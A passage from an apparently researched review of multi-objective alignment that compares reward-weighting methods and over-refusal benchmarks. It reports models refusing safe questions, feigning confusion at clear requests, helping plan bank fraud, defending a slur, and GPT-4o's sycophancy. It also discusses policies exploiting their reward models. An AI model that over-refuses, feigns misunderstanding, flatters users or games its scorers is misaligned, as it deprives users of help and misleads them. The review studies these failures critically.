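These figures also limit how low the LambdaMix corner policies can score. The highest average helpfulness in the sweep is at least 5.586 and the span is 1.931, so average helpfulness is at least 3.65 even at the harmlessness corner. Karouzos and Aletras report an average harmlessness of 8.622 at a harmlessness weight of 0.6, and the span is 1.982, so average harmlessness is at least 6.64 at every setting in the sweep. Positive scores mean safe on the Beaver scale, so even the helpfulness corner policy's replies were, on average, well within the safe range.

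The refusals that Vu and colleagues printed scored between −6.72 and −0.46 for helpfulness. If the Beaver versions in the two papers give similar scores, a policy that refused everything would average far below the harmlessness corner policy's 3.65. The corner policy therefore probably does more than refuse in most of its replies, as when it declined the marketing question but suggested ethical strategies. However, a fifth of its replies could still be bare refusals scoring −5 if the others averaged 5.8. The test also had no separate set of plainly harmless questions.

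### Dominated policies and unresponsive ones

The specialists are a better test of the third sign because the five models in each set differ only in their weighting. Another model from the same set dominated ten of the 40 specialists, which covered four base models and two algorithms. Some of the ten may be corner policies. But if helpfulness never falls as its weight rises, the helpfulness corner policy has the highest helpfulness score in its set, so no other model in the set can dominate it unless the two tie exactly on helpfulness. The same holds for harmlessness. The reversal counts therefore rule out a dominated helpfulness corner in four of the eight sets and a dominated harmlessness corner in three others.

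Dominance means very little if the policies hardly differ. For the prompt-conditioned version of Olmo 3 7B, one setting dominated all ten others, so at least one corner setting was dominated. But the model had mostly failed to respond to the weights. Both scores spanned less than 0.5 points, and each fell at five of the ten steps that should have raised it, about as often as random fluctuations would produce.

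Another experiment shows that a corner weight can have little effect even when training uses it. Karouzos and Aletras varied the reward weights but always generated the training replies with an equal mix of the two adapters. The Qwen3.5-9B model then had spans of only 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.17 for harmlessness. The spans were no wider when they varied the adapter mix and kept the reward weights equal. The model offered much choice between the two rewards only when each mixture learned from its own replies with its own reward weights.

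The published Olmo 3 7B results for merging are poor evidence about the corners because two of the reported helpfulness spans conflict. The merged corner specialists had no reversals and a span of 2.95, so the two end models must differ by 2.95 points. Those end models should be the GDPO corner specialists, but the span of all five GDPO specialists was only 0.53.

### Following instructions without solving the problem

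A mathematics task gives clearer results when one reward has all the weight, because a program can check both rewards. Karouzos and Aletras added two constraints to each school mathematics problem, such as using at most 40 words or no commas. The first reward was for a correct number inside a marked answer block. The second was for the share of constraints the reply satisfied.

Qwen3.6-27B with LambdaMix showed a steady trade-off. With all the weight on accuracy, it solved 95.3% of the problems and met 74.5% of the constraints. With all the weight on compliance, it solved 47.0% and met 97.8%.

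Training separately for compliance had a worse effect. When Karouzos and Aletras merged the two single-reward GDPO models in varying proportions, accuracy changed by 0.75 from one end to the other, without reversing direction. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the compliance-only model solved at most 25% of the problems. The starting model must have solved at least 47.9%, because its hypervolume on this task, 0.4788, is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance, which can't exceed 1.

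LambdaMix scored 97.8% on compliance, so the separate model could beat it by at most 2.2 percentage points on that reward, yet the separate model's accuracy was at least 22 points lower. Joint training is a plausible explanation, because the compliance adapter in LambdaMix had also learned from mixed replies and from the accuracy reward, while the separate model had learned only from compliance. A corner policy's training history can therefore matter a great deal, even when the other reward has no weight in the final setting.

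The model may still have been able to do arithmetic despite its low accuracy. A correct number outside the answer block counted as wrong, and training only on the constraints did not reward the model for keeping the block. A 40-word limit also leaves little room for working. By the three signs, this is a severe sacrifice of accuracy but not clearly collapse, since the replies still followed the instructions that the reward measured.

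### When the weight caps an objective's influence

Some newer methods try to stop one objective from harming another during optimisation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RACO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without reward models. Each objective has its own loss, similar to DPO's. Adding the gradients of these losses in proportion to the preference weights can improve one objective while making another worse, so RACO adds a correction designed to help the objective that would otherwise improve least.

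Chen and colleagues found that this correction could favour the less important objective too much. They fixed this by capping each objective's share of the correction at its preference weight. In their summarisation tests, the cap helped most at the unequal weightings of 0.8 and 0.2.

The RACO sweeps ran from 0.2 to 0.8, but we can work out from the algorithm what would happen if one objective had all the weight. An objective with a weight of 0 has a cap of 0, so it would drop out of both the weighted sum and the correction. RACO would then become ordinary single-objective training with somewhat larger steps. Without the cap, the correction could still protect the unweighted objective.

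The safety experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. When harmlessness had most, but not all, of the weight, the rival methods scored slightly higher than RACO on harmlessness but much lower on helpfulness. The prompts came from BeaverTails, so these results don't show whether the models would also refuse harmless questions.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the replies, instructing it to put harmlessness first. On the instruction-tuned Gemma model, at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO won only 48% of its comparisons with one rival method and 46% with the other. They attribute such results to the judge's priorities. A judge that puts harmlessness first may well prefer a policy that gives up too much helpfulness, so adding a judge won't necessarily reveal that loss.

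*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAGE, a method that adjusts a language model's choices as it writes, without changing the model itself. CAGE treats the objectives as competing sponsors. For each possible next token, an objective can offer an incentive no larger than its reward score multiplied by its weight, so an objective with zero weight can offer nothing. Each objective pays for whatever it offers. The model favours tokens with larger total incentives, subject to a KL penalty with coefficient τ.

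At a corner, where only one objective is active, the theory behind CAGE adds to the usual KL penalty a second penalty based on the candidate token whose probability has fallen by the largest factor. This second penalty is 0.69τ if that token's probability is halved and 4.6τ if it is divided by 100. Chen and colleagues interpret it as protection against concentrating on a few responses. It could help preserve alternatives to a refusal, but it protects unhelpful alternatives just as much as helpful ones. It also depends only on the worst-affected token, so once the policy has suppressed one token a hundredfold, suppressing others by the same factor doesn't increase the penalty.

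### How reward scores can hide collapse

All three measures of a sweep can look good when a corner policy is bad. Adding a policy to a sweep never lowers its hypervolume, however poor the policy is. On Karouzos and Aletras's scale, LambdaMix's equal-weight policy has a hypervolume of 0.787 by itself. Adding a policy that refused everything and scored −5 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness would raise the hypervolume to 0.831, because the new policy would have the highest harmlessness score.

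A wide span can also be a bad sign. In the mathematics task, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had an accuracy span of 0.767 on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 0.483 for LambdaMix, but the extra range came from lower accuracy. Similarly, a model that collapsed into refusals when harmlessness had all the weight would have a wider helpfulness span. Checking for reversals wouldn't reveal the collapse either, since a model that refused more often as the harmlessness weight rose could have none.

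The choice of scorer also makes the results harder to interpret. Karouzos and Aletras used the same Beaver models to train and evaluate their policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a policy that exploits an error in one of those models appears on the plot to have improved. Chen and colleagues' main summarisation results for RACO instead measure how strongly a policy favours the better of two existing summaries. This avoids the noise of a learned judge, but it can't detect degenerate output because the policy doesn't write anything during the test.

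Several additional measures would make collapse easier to see:

- The refusal rate on harmless questions, including safe questions with alarming words, would reveal over-refusal, which average rewards missed in Liang and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO.
- Reply length, compared with the starting model's, would help to identify padding at the helpfulness corner. Readers would still have to judge whether the extra text was useful.
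- The share of nearly identical replies to unrelated prompts would test the first sign of collapse directly.
- Human ratings could test the second sign, provided that raters have instructions on how to treat an empty but harmless reply.

General measures of text quality are a weaker substitute. Rame and colleagues checked their merged summarisation models with perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Perplexity can catch broken sentences, but a stock refusal would probably score well because it is fluent and predictable.

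Sweeps also need more settings near the corners. For the five requests from Vu and colleagues' study, the safe alternative overtook the refusal at helpfulness weights between 0.08 and 0.42. A sweep in steps of 0.25 has only one setting in that range, and a sweep that starts at 0.2 misses the lower part of it. Testing weights such as 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same prompts, and publishing a random sample of the replies, would show more clearly where refusals replace useful answers.

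## Experiments with models that read the preference from the prompt

A model that reads the preference from its prompt can produce every setting of a weight sweep after one round of training, including those with all the weight on one reward. However, the numbers in the prompt may not mean the same thing as preference weights in MORLHF. Rewards-in-Context, for example, turns a weight of 0 on helpfulness into a request for a reply with the lowest helpfulness score. With all the weight on harmlessness, its model often claims not to understand the user. The harmlessness reward may be only part of the reason, since the prompt also specifies the lowest helpfulness score.

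### How Rewards-in-Context works

Yang and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B and the HH-RLHF conversations. They scored every response with each reward model, then rescaled the scores so that each reward had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They rounded each response's scores to one decimal place and wrote them into its prompt, with a marker for each reward. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to write responses whose scores match the numbers in the prompt. This is supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. The data includes poor responses with their low scores, so the model also learns what an unhelpful response looks like.

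The original data contain few responses near the Pareto front, so a second stage adds more. The model answers 20,000 training prompts with target scores set to the maximum for every reward except one, which gets a random target. The reward models score the new responses, and a filter discards any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every reward. The model then trains on the rest, labelled with the scores they actually received. Yang and colleagues ran this stage twice for harmlessness and helpfulness.

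The filter does little to prevent collapse. A response in the top 30% for harmlessness passes the filter no matter how unhelpful it is, so an empty but safe reply can enter the training data as a good example of high harmlessness and low helpfulness.

The scores are rough. Ray2333, the developer of both scorers, reports that *gpt2 large harmless reward model* predicts the preferred response in 73.7% of test pairs and *gpt2 large helpful reward model* does so in 72.6%. Requesting an extreme score therefore favours responses that these small models overrate, as well as responses that are actually better.

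### From weights to target scores

At inference, the user supplies preference weights and a formula translates them into target scores. With N rewards, the version in the main experiments is:

- If a reward's weight is at least 1/N, its target is the maximum score.
- If its weight w is less than 1/N, its target is min + N × w × (max − min).

Yang and colleagues took the minimum and maximum, about −4 and +4, from random samples of a normal distribution so that a few outliers in the data wouldn't determine the range. With two rewards and a weight of 0.1, the target is −4 + 2 × 0.1 × 8 = −2.4. They also tested a linear formula, min + w × (max − min), and one they call p = 2, which divides each weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights before scaling it to the same range. The table gives the targets from all three formulas, with harmlessness first.

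| Weights | Main formula | p = 2 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +4, +4 | +1.66, +1.66 | 0, 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | +4, −2.4 | +3.95, −3.12 | +3.2, −3.2 |
| (1, 0) | +4, −4 | +4, −4 | +4, −4 |

The formulas give different targets at equal weights but the same targets when one reward has all the weight. In MORLHF, a weight of 0 on helpfulness removes it from the objective, whereas in Rewards-in-Context it sets a target helpfulness score four standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one response in 32,000 would score that low.

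At a small positive weight of 0.1, the main formula still sets the target helpfulness score so low that more than 99% of responses would exceed it. The target reaches the average at a weight of 0.25 with the main formula, about 0.37 with p = 2, and 0.5 with the linear formula.

Yang and colleagues assume a trade-off between rewards and derive the targets by maximising a weighted sum of scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, under a limit on their combined size. For p = 2, the squares of the rescaled scores can add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on harmlessness sets its target to 1, which leaves 0 for helpfulness. The main formula is based on the limiting case p = ∞, where each score has its own limit, so both can reach their maximum. That solution would request the best score on every reward whatever the weights. To make the model respond to the user's weights, they chose to add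 a rule that lowers a reward's target when its weight is below 1/N, down to the worst score at a weight of 0.

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), another method from the same month, treats unspecified qualities in the opposite way. It trains a model to match the user's stated targets while maximising every quality the user leaves unspecified. A user who sets no target for helpfulness is therefore requesting as much of it as possible.

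### Professed confusion and harmful compliance

Yang and colleagues print replies to three conversations, each at three weightings. One user wants pranks involving a pen and complains that some earlier suggestions had nothing to do with pens. Another wants to use a false identity to get a job at a bank. The third asks whether a slur for people with mental disabilities is ever appropriate, and says they use it only as an insult.

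| Conversation | All weight on harmlessness | Equal weights | All weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen pranks | Says it doesn't understand and asks for more information | Also says it doesn't understand, but calls a crude suggestion funny | Offers crude pranks, one of them unrelated to pens |
| False identity | Asks what a false identity is | Gives ordinary job-application advice and ignores the fraud | Helps to plan the fraud |
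| Slur | Says it isn't sure what the user is asking | Says the word is disrespectful, but contradicts itself about whether it is an insult | Defends the word in some situations |

With all the weight on harmlessness, the model never refuses, but gives replies such as "What do you mean? I'm sorry, I don't understand." This is misleading when the question is clear, and it invites the user to ask again, whereas "I can't help with that" would make clear that the model has understood the request and won't fulfil it. A test that counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" would miss replies that claim not to understand.

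The three replies are also nearly interchangeable, which is the first sign of collapse. The pen and false-identity replies both begin by asking what the user means. In the false-identity reply, the model twice asks for an explanation and twice says it isn't sure it understands. The reply about the slur ends by copying a sentence almost word for word from the assistant's earlier turn. Yang and colleagues say the model often claims not to understand at this setting, but give no rate. The user doesn't ask an ordinary factual question in any of the three conversations, so the examples don't show whether the model would also claim not to understand one.

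The low helpfulness target is a plausible cause of these replies, because saying "I don't understand" is about as unhelpful as a fluent reply can be. It can't be the only cause, because the model also says it doesn't understand the question about pranks at equal weights, where the main formula sets the targets for both rewards to the highest score. Similar replies in the training data, or the difficulty of following a long conversation, may also have contributed.

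The equal-weight request may also be hard to fulfil because the helpfulness reward favours thorough, detailed answers and so, as Lee and colleagues point out, conflicts with harmlessness. Suppose, for illustration, that the two scores were roughly normal and had a correlation of −0.65 in the training data. Their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.84, so a request for +4 on both rewards would be more than nine standard deviations from the average. The gap between them would have a standard deviation of 1.82, so the corner's request for +4 and −4 would be only 4.4 standard deviations from the average. The original training data would then contain better examples of harmless, unhelpful replies than of replies that excel at both, although the second training stage would partly correct this.

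The harmful replies should be interpreted with the same caution. Putting all the weight on helpfulness sets the target scores to +4 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, so the model is prompted for an answer that is harmful as well as helpful. A policy trained on helpfulness alone might also have helped with the fraud, since the helpfulness reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained almost always scored an answer to a dangerous request above a refusal. But these examples can't show that indifference to harm would have been enough to produce the harmful replies. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful target scores with any method of this type, and they recommend extra checks and filters.

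By the three signs, the reply about the false identity is harmful specialisation because it answers the question. The reply about pranks is closer to a failure of helpfulness, because the user had complained about suggestions unrelated to pens and the model offered another, largely repeated from earlier in the conversation.

A direct test would keep the harmlessness target at +4 and vary only the helpfulness target, for instance to −4, 0 and +4, on a large set of harmless questions. If the model stopped saying it was confused when the helpfulness target was 0, the translation would be responsible. Replies from ordinary RLHF policies with all the weight on harmlessness would also help, but Yang and colleagues don't include any.

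The closest available comparison is Lee and colleagues' model, which also reads weights from its prompt but is trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. A reward with a weight of 0 therefore adds nothing to the sum, whether it is high or low. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined the hunting question outright and did not claim to be confused. Both models are based on Llama 2 7B, so the contrast is suggestive, but the questions and training data differ.

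### How the method compares with single-reward training

Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with two baselines on 2,000 test prompts. For the first, MORLHF, they trained a separate policy with PPO at each harmlessness weight (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1), using a KL coefficient of 0.2. For the second, they merged single-reward PPO models, as in rewarded soups. Rewards-in-Context had the best Pareto front, and MORLHF consistently did better than merging. Rewards-in-Context used about 153 GPU hours, roughly a quarter as many as merging and a tenth as many as MORLHF.

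The methods started from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of putting preferences in the prompt. Both baselines began with a version of Llama 2 that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on preferred responses, while Rewards-in-Context began with the base model. This mattered most for summaries of Reddit posts. The base model scored well on faithfulness to the post, but fine-tuning lowered that score, and it was hard to raise again with PPO. A policy trained only for faithfulness can therefore score poorly on faithfulness because of the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning.

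In an experiment with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, Yang and colleagues found that single-reward policies excel at their own reward and lag on the others. Among three policies that weighted these rewards equally, Rewards-in-Context gave the most balanced scores. All these scores are averages from a chart, and Yang and colleagues print none of the policies' replies, so the results are evidence of specialisation but don't show whether any single-reward policy had collapsed.

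The target set by a given weight also depends on the number of rewards. A weight of 0.1 becomes a target of −2.4 with two rewards but −1.6 with three, because the cut-off falls from one half to one third. Putting all the weight on harmlessness still sets the targets for helpfulness and humour as low as possible.

Padding is difficult to study in these experiments because Yang and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens during evaluation, or 48 for summaries. Singhal and colleagues' PPO policy for long-form questions averaged 230 tokens, so the 128-token limit would have cut its typical reply nearly in half. Under such a limit, a helpfulness policy that padded every answer could look much like one that used the space well.

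The good front may also depend on which reward models do the scoring. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing replies with reward models not used in training, their own method stayed ahead, but they report that Rewards-in-Context "collapses". They are referring to a severe drop in performance, and don't describe the replies as degenerate. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models used in training instead of the qualities those models were meant to measure. This is plausible, because the method is trained to reproduce those models' scores to one decimal place.

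### Rewards that rise together

Ignoring a reward differs most from setting a low target for it when the two rewards are positively correlated. In that case, the covariance rule predicts that training on either reward will initially raise both, whereas Rewards-in-Context prompts the model for a reply that scores very high on one and very low on the other.

Yang and colleagues tested two pairs of correlated rewards. One pair was two general reward models trained on very similar data, with a correlation of 0.60 on HH-RLHF. The other was the length and reading difficulty of Reddit summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear Pareto front. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned the correlation and mostly followed one reward while ignoring the other.

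The translation probably made matters worse. The difference between two standardised scores with a correlation of 0.60 has a standard deviation of only 0.89. A prompt with +4 for one and −4 for the other therefore requires a difference almost nine standard deviations from the average, and the model will have seen hardly any examples like it. There may also be little trade-off between the rewards, since similar reward models mostly prefer the same replies. A poor front in this experiment reflects a failure to follow the prompt, and is weak evidence of what either reward would produce alone.

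### Multi-Objective Control

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, Multi-Objective Control, which writes the preference weights into the prompt and trains the model with PPO on two objectives. The first is the usual weighted sum of rewards. The second uses the preference weights as a target and penalizes the model when its average rewards are too far from them. An algorithm adjusts the balance between the two objectives during training.

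To compare rewards with weights, the method first rescales each reward:

rescaled reward = (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1.

The running mean and standard deviation change during training. A rescaled reward of 1 corresponds to the running mean, and 0 corresponds to two standard deviations below it. At the harmlessness corner, the penalty therefore pulls harmlessness towards its running mean and helpfulness towards a point two standard deviations below its own. The weighted sum rewards further gains in harmlessness but gives no weight to helpfulness.

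The penalty applies only when the mean squared error exceeds 0.1. If harmlessness is exactly on target and the error is averaged over the two rewards, the penalty stops once mean helpfulness is about 1.1 standard deviations below the running mean. This is less extreme than the −4 in Rewards-in-Context, but it still specifies low helpfulness instead of leaving helpfulness unconstrained. Equal weights, oddly, set both targets one standard deviation below the mean, so raising the rewards is left to the weighted sum.

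The main experiments again use Llama 2 7B, the HH-RLHF prompts and the same two scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The rank correlation in the table measures how consistently the balance between the two rewards follows the weights.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Rank correlation | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 10.22 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 1.00 |
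| Rewards-in-Context | 9.26 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 0.78 |
| MORLHF, five weightings | 9.05 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 1.00 |
| Merged models | 8.91 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 1.00 |

The rank correlation can be perfect even when the model collapses. It depends on the angle of each policy's average scores, measured from a fixed reference point at −2 on both rewards. Suppose two policies both score 0.5 for harmlessness, but one scores 0 for helpfulness and the other −1. The second is strictly worse, but its angle is closer to the harmlessness axis, so it is ranked as favoring harmlessness more strongly. He and colleagues say that higher rewards are not always better for their purpose, because they want the output to match the user's preference. By that standard, making replies less helpful when harmlessness has all the weight counts as success.

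In an ablation with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the penalty lowered the rank correlation from 0.96 to 0.56 and the hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. With the penalty alone, the model hardly followed the weights, and its hypervolume was 1.9. A weight of 0 means indifference only in the version without the penalty, so that version's replies at the harmlessness corner would be especially informative, but the published results include only its scores.

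In the same study, Rewards-in-Context responded weakly to the weights when there were three rewards. The rank correlation between the harmlessness weight and the harmlessness score was 0.23, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero over 11 weightings. The correlation for Multi-Objective Control was 0.83.

### Plain questions at and near the corners

Unlike Yang et al., He et al. include a few replies to ordinary questions. One question asked which superpower the model would not want. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model named the power to run fast. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed popular superpowers, wished the user a fun day and said goodbye. With equal weights, it asked which superhero the user would rather be. Only the all-harmlessness setting produced a direct answer, even though it had the lowest helpfulness target.

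Another user asked how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on humour, the model recommended a really big hat. With all the weight on helpfulness, it suggested approaching slowly and perhaps throwing food. He and colleagues describe this as practical advice, but it could get someone killed. Both replies address the question, but a high helpfulness weight doesn't guarantee good advice, particularly from a small model released in 2023.

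The paper also compares Multi-Objective Control with Rewards-in-Context when one objective has nearly all the weight. In one example, harmlessness has 0.91 of the weight and the user asks for the real identity of Green Arrow, a comic-book hero. Multi-Objective Control names Oliver Queen. Rewards-in-Context gives the same name but adds that it isn't certain and that the user should check. The main formula would set the helpfulness target for Rewards-in-Context at −2.56 here, but the reply is still correct, just cautious.

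In the example at the opposite end, which puts 0.97 of the weight on helpfulness, the user asks which fruits are good for someone with low potassium. Multi-Objective Control lists five fruits, though only bananas and oranges are especially rich in potassium. Rewards-in-Context gives a reply that calls many fruits healthy and recommends seeing a doctor. Its targets would be +4 for helpfulness and −3.52 for harmlessness, so this evasive reply is close to the opposite of what the prompt specified.

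He and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their method, and they don't include Rewards-in-Context's replies at the exact corners. Still, the examples suggest that a low helpfulness target doesn't automatically make a model profess confusion. The model can answer a simple question correctly when prompted for an unhelpful reply, and it can evade one when prompted for a helpful reply. The content of the question seems to matter too, since all three of Yang and colleagues' conversations involved crude, fraudulent or offensive material.

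## Evidence from released chat models

No released assistant is known to put all the weight on one reward. Released models can show what happens when the balance shifts towards one quality, but developers usually change several things at once and rarely publish their reward weights. In April 2025, GPT-4o became noticeably sycophantic after OpenAI updated it with an additional reward based on user feedback. Two years earlier, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of a set of safe questions. Among newer models, those that refuse more safe requests are no longer reliably safer, although within a model family, the safer versions often still refuse more of them. The closest industry examples to training for helpfulness alone are the "helpful-only" models that Anthropic uses in internal tests, and its descriptions suggest that they comply with requests rather than produce degenerate text.

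### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals assess, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The post adds that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

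The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

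An invented example shows how this could happen even when neither reward has nearly all the weight. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the feedback reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. The weighted sum favours the candid reply until the feedback reward has a third of the weight. With β at 0.1, a feedback weight of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the candid reply by about 7. A feedback weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by about 12, even though the primary reward still has half the weight.

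OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly reused the measure behind the new reward, and a model that had learned to please raters would do well on both. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively.

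The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

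The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says that OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The problem it describes is in what the reward measured, whereas the later post also blames the balance between rewards. The two explanations are compatible. In 2023, human raters and preference models already preferred sycophantic replies some of the time, so a reward built from user ratings probably favored sycophancy from the start, and its weight determined how much this affected the model's replies.

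The update doesn't meet the criterion for collapse. The replies still responded to what users wrote, and the test users liked them, which is roughly what a thumbs-up reward measures. It is better evidence that a single added reward can do harm well before it has all the weight. That conclusion depends on what OpenAI calls an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes only the feedback signal, and the rollback undid every change at once.

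### Over-refusal in 2023 and 2024

The opposite complaint, that assistants refuse too much, was mostly anecdotal until *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for it. The test has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are safe ones minimally edited to make them unsafe, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

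Röttger and colleagues read every reply themselves. A partial refusal combines refusing with answering, as when Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to kill time at an airport.

| Model | Full refusals of safe questions | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
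| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used an alarming word in a safe context, including one about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. It usually recognised the context but still refused. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The safe questions that GPT-4 refused were mostly about fictional characters' private details, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions.

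These results show that a refusal rate is weak evidence about how a model was trained. Removing the system prompt halved Llama 2's total refusals, full and partial, without any retraining. The wording of refusals is weak evidence too. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used the same short sentence. Those refusals alone would suggest collapse, but GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the safe questions in full. Llama 2 refused far more often, and its refusals were longer and more varied.

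XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder questions. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm, and rewrote each one into five safer versions. Three other models then voted on which versions were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, plus 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the supposedly safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

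Refusal rates on the hard subset varied enormously among the 32 models tested, and they often changed sharply between versions:

| Family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (2023) | 12.7% (2024) |
| Llama 70B | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 91.0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (1.0) | 88.0% (1.5) |

Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models gain safety by also refusing more safe prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that account, since the version that refused fewer safe prompts also refused only 62% of harmful ones. Gemini changed in the opposite direction, refusing more harmful prompts and more safe ones.

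The hard subset overstates everyday refusal rates because it contains prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of them but 73% of the full set. Some of the prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues calculate, as an illustration, that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be around 1,450 prompts, which is more than the hard subset contains. Choosing prompts that several models refuse would tend to concentrate the harmful ones in the hard subset. This would raise the correlation, since refusing those prompts would be correct even though they are labeled safe.

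### Safety and over-refusal in newer models

A much larger audit from 2026 found no such relation. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.032 between refusing benign prompts and producing unsafe content in response to harmful ones. Some of their results on OR-Bench prompts show why:

| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Benign prompts refused |
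|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the old trade-off, but Qwen does better than Llama on both measures, and Airavata, a model developed for India, does badly on both.

The change from 0.89 to about zero can't be read as a trend, because the two studies measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals as safe, so a model that refused more often in general scored higher on both of their measures. Al Hasan and Biswas also count harmless answers to harmful prompts as safe, so a model can score as safe without refusing. Several of their models almost never gave unsafe replies, and a measure that hardly varies is unlikely to correlate strongly with another. The two judge models' classifications also differed substantially for harmful compliance, though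 they matched well for over-refusal. Many of the audited models date from 2023 and 2024, although the audit is recent.

Tests of newer commercial models give similar results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found no significant correlation between safety violations and over-refusal. Over-refusal was rare overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of benign instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%. In model families that seldom violated the rules, the more conservative versions tended to refuse more benign instructions. On biology questions, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models tested but could barely separate risky prompts from benign ones. Grok 4.20 separated them better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

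The trade-off can be absent from comparisons between developers and still exist within one developer's model family. Suppose an assistant gives each prompt a risk score and refuses prompts that score above a threshold. Safe prompts have a mean score of 0, harmful prompts have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the assistant refuses 16% of safe prompts and 84% of harmful ones. With a threshold of 0, it refuses 50% and 98%. More weight on harmlessness would presumably act like a lower threshold. An assistant that separates the two kinds of prompt better, with a mean of 4 for harmful prompts, can refuse 98% of them and only 2% of safe ones by using a threshold of 2. Comparisons between developers mix differences in threshold with differences in how well assistants separate safe from harmful prompts, so the trade-off can disappear from the averages even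 though each developer still faces it.

Developers report far lower refusal rates than any of these for ordinary requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%, a difference within the margin of error. The share of prohibited requests that received harmless replies rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests and replied harmlessly to 99.78% of prohibited ones.

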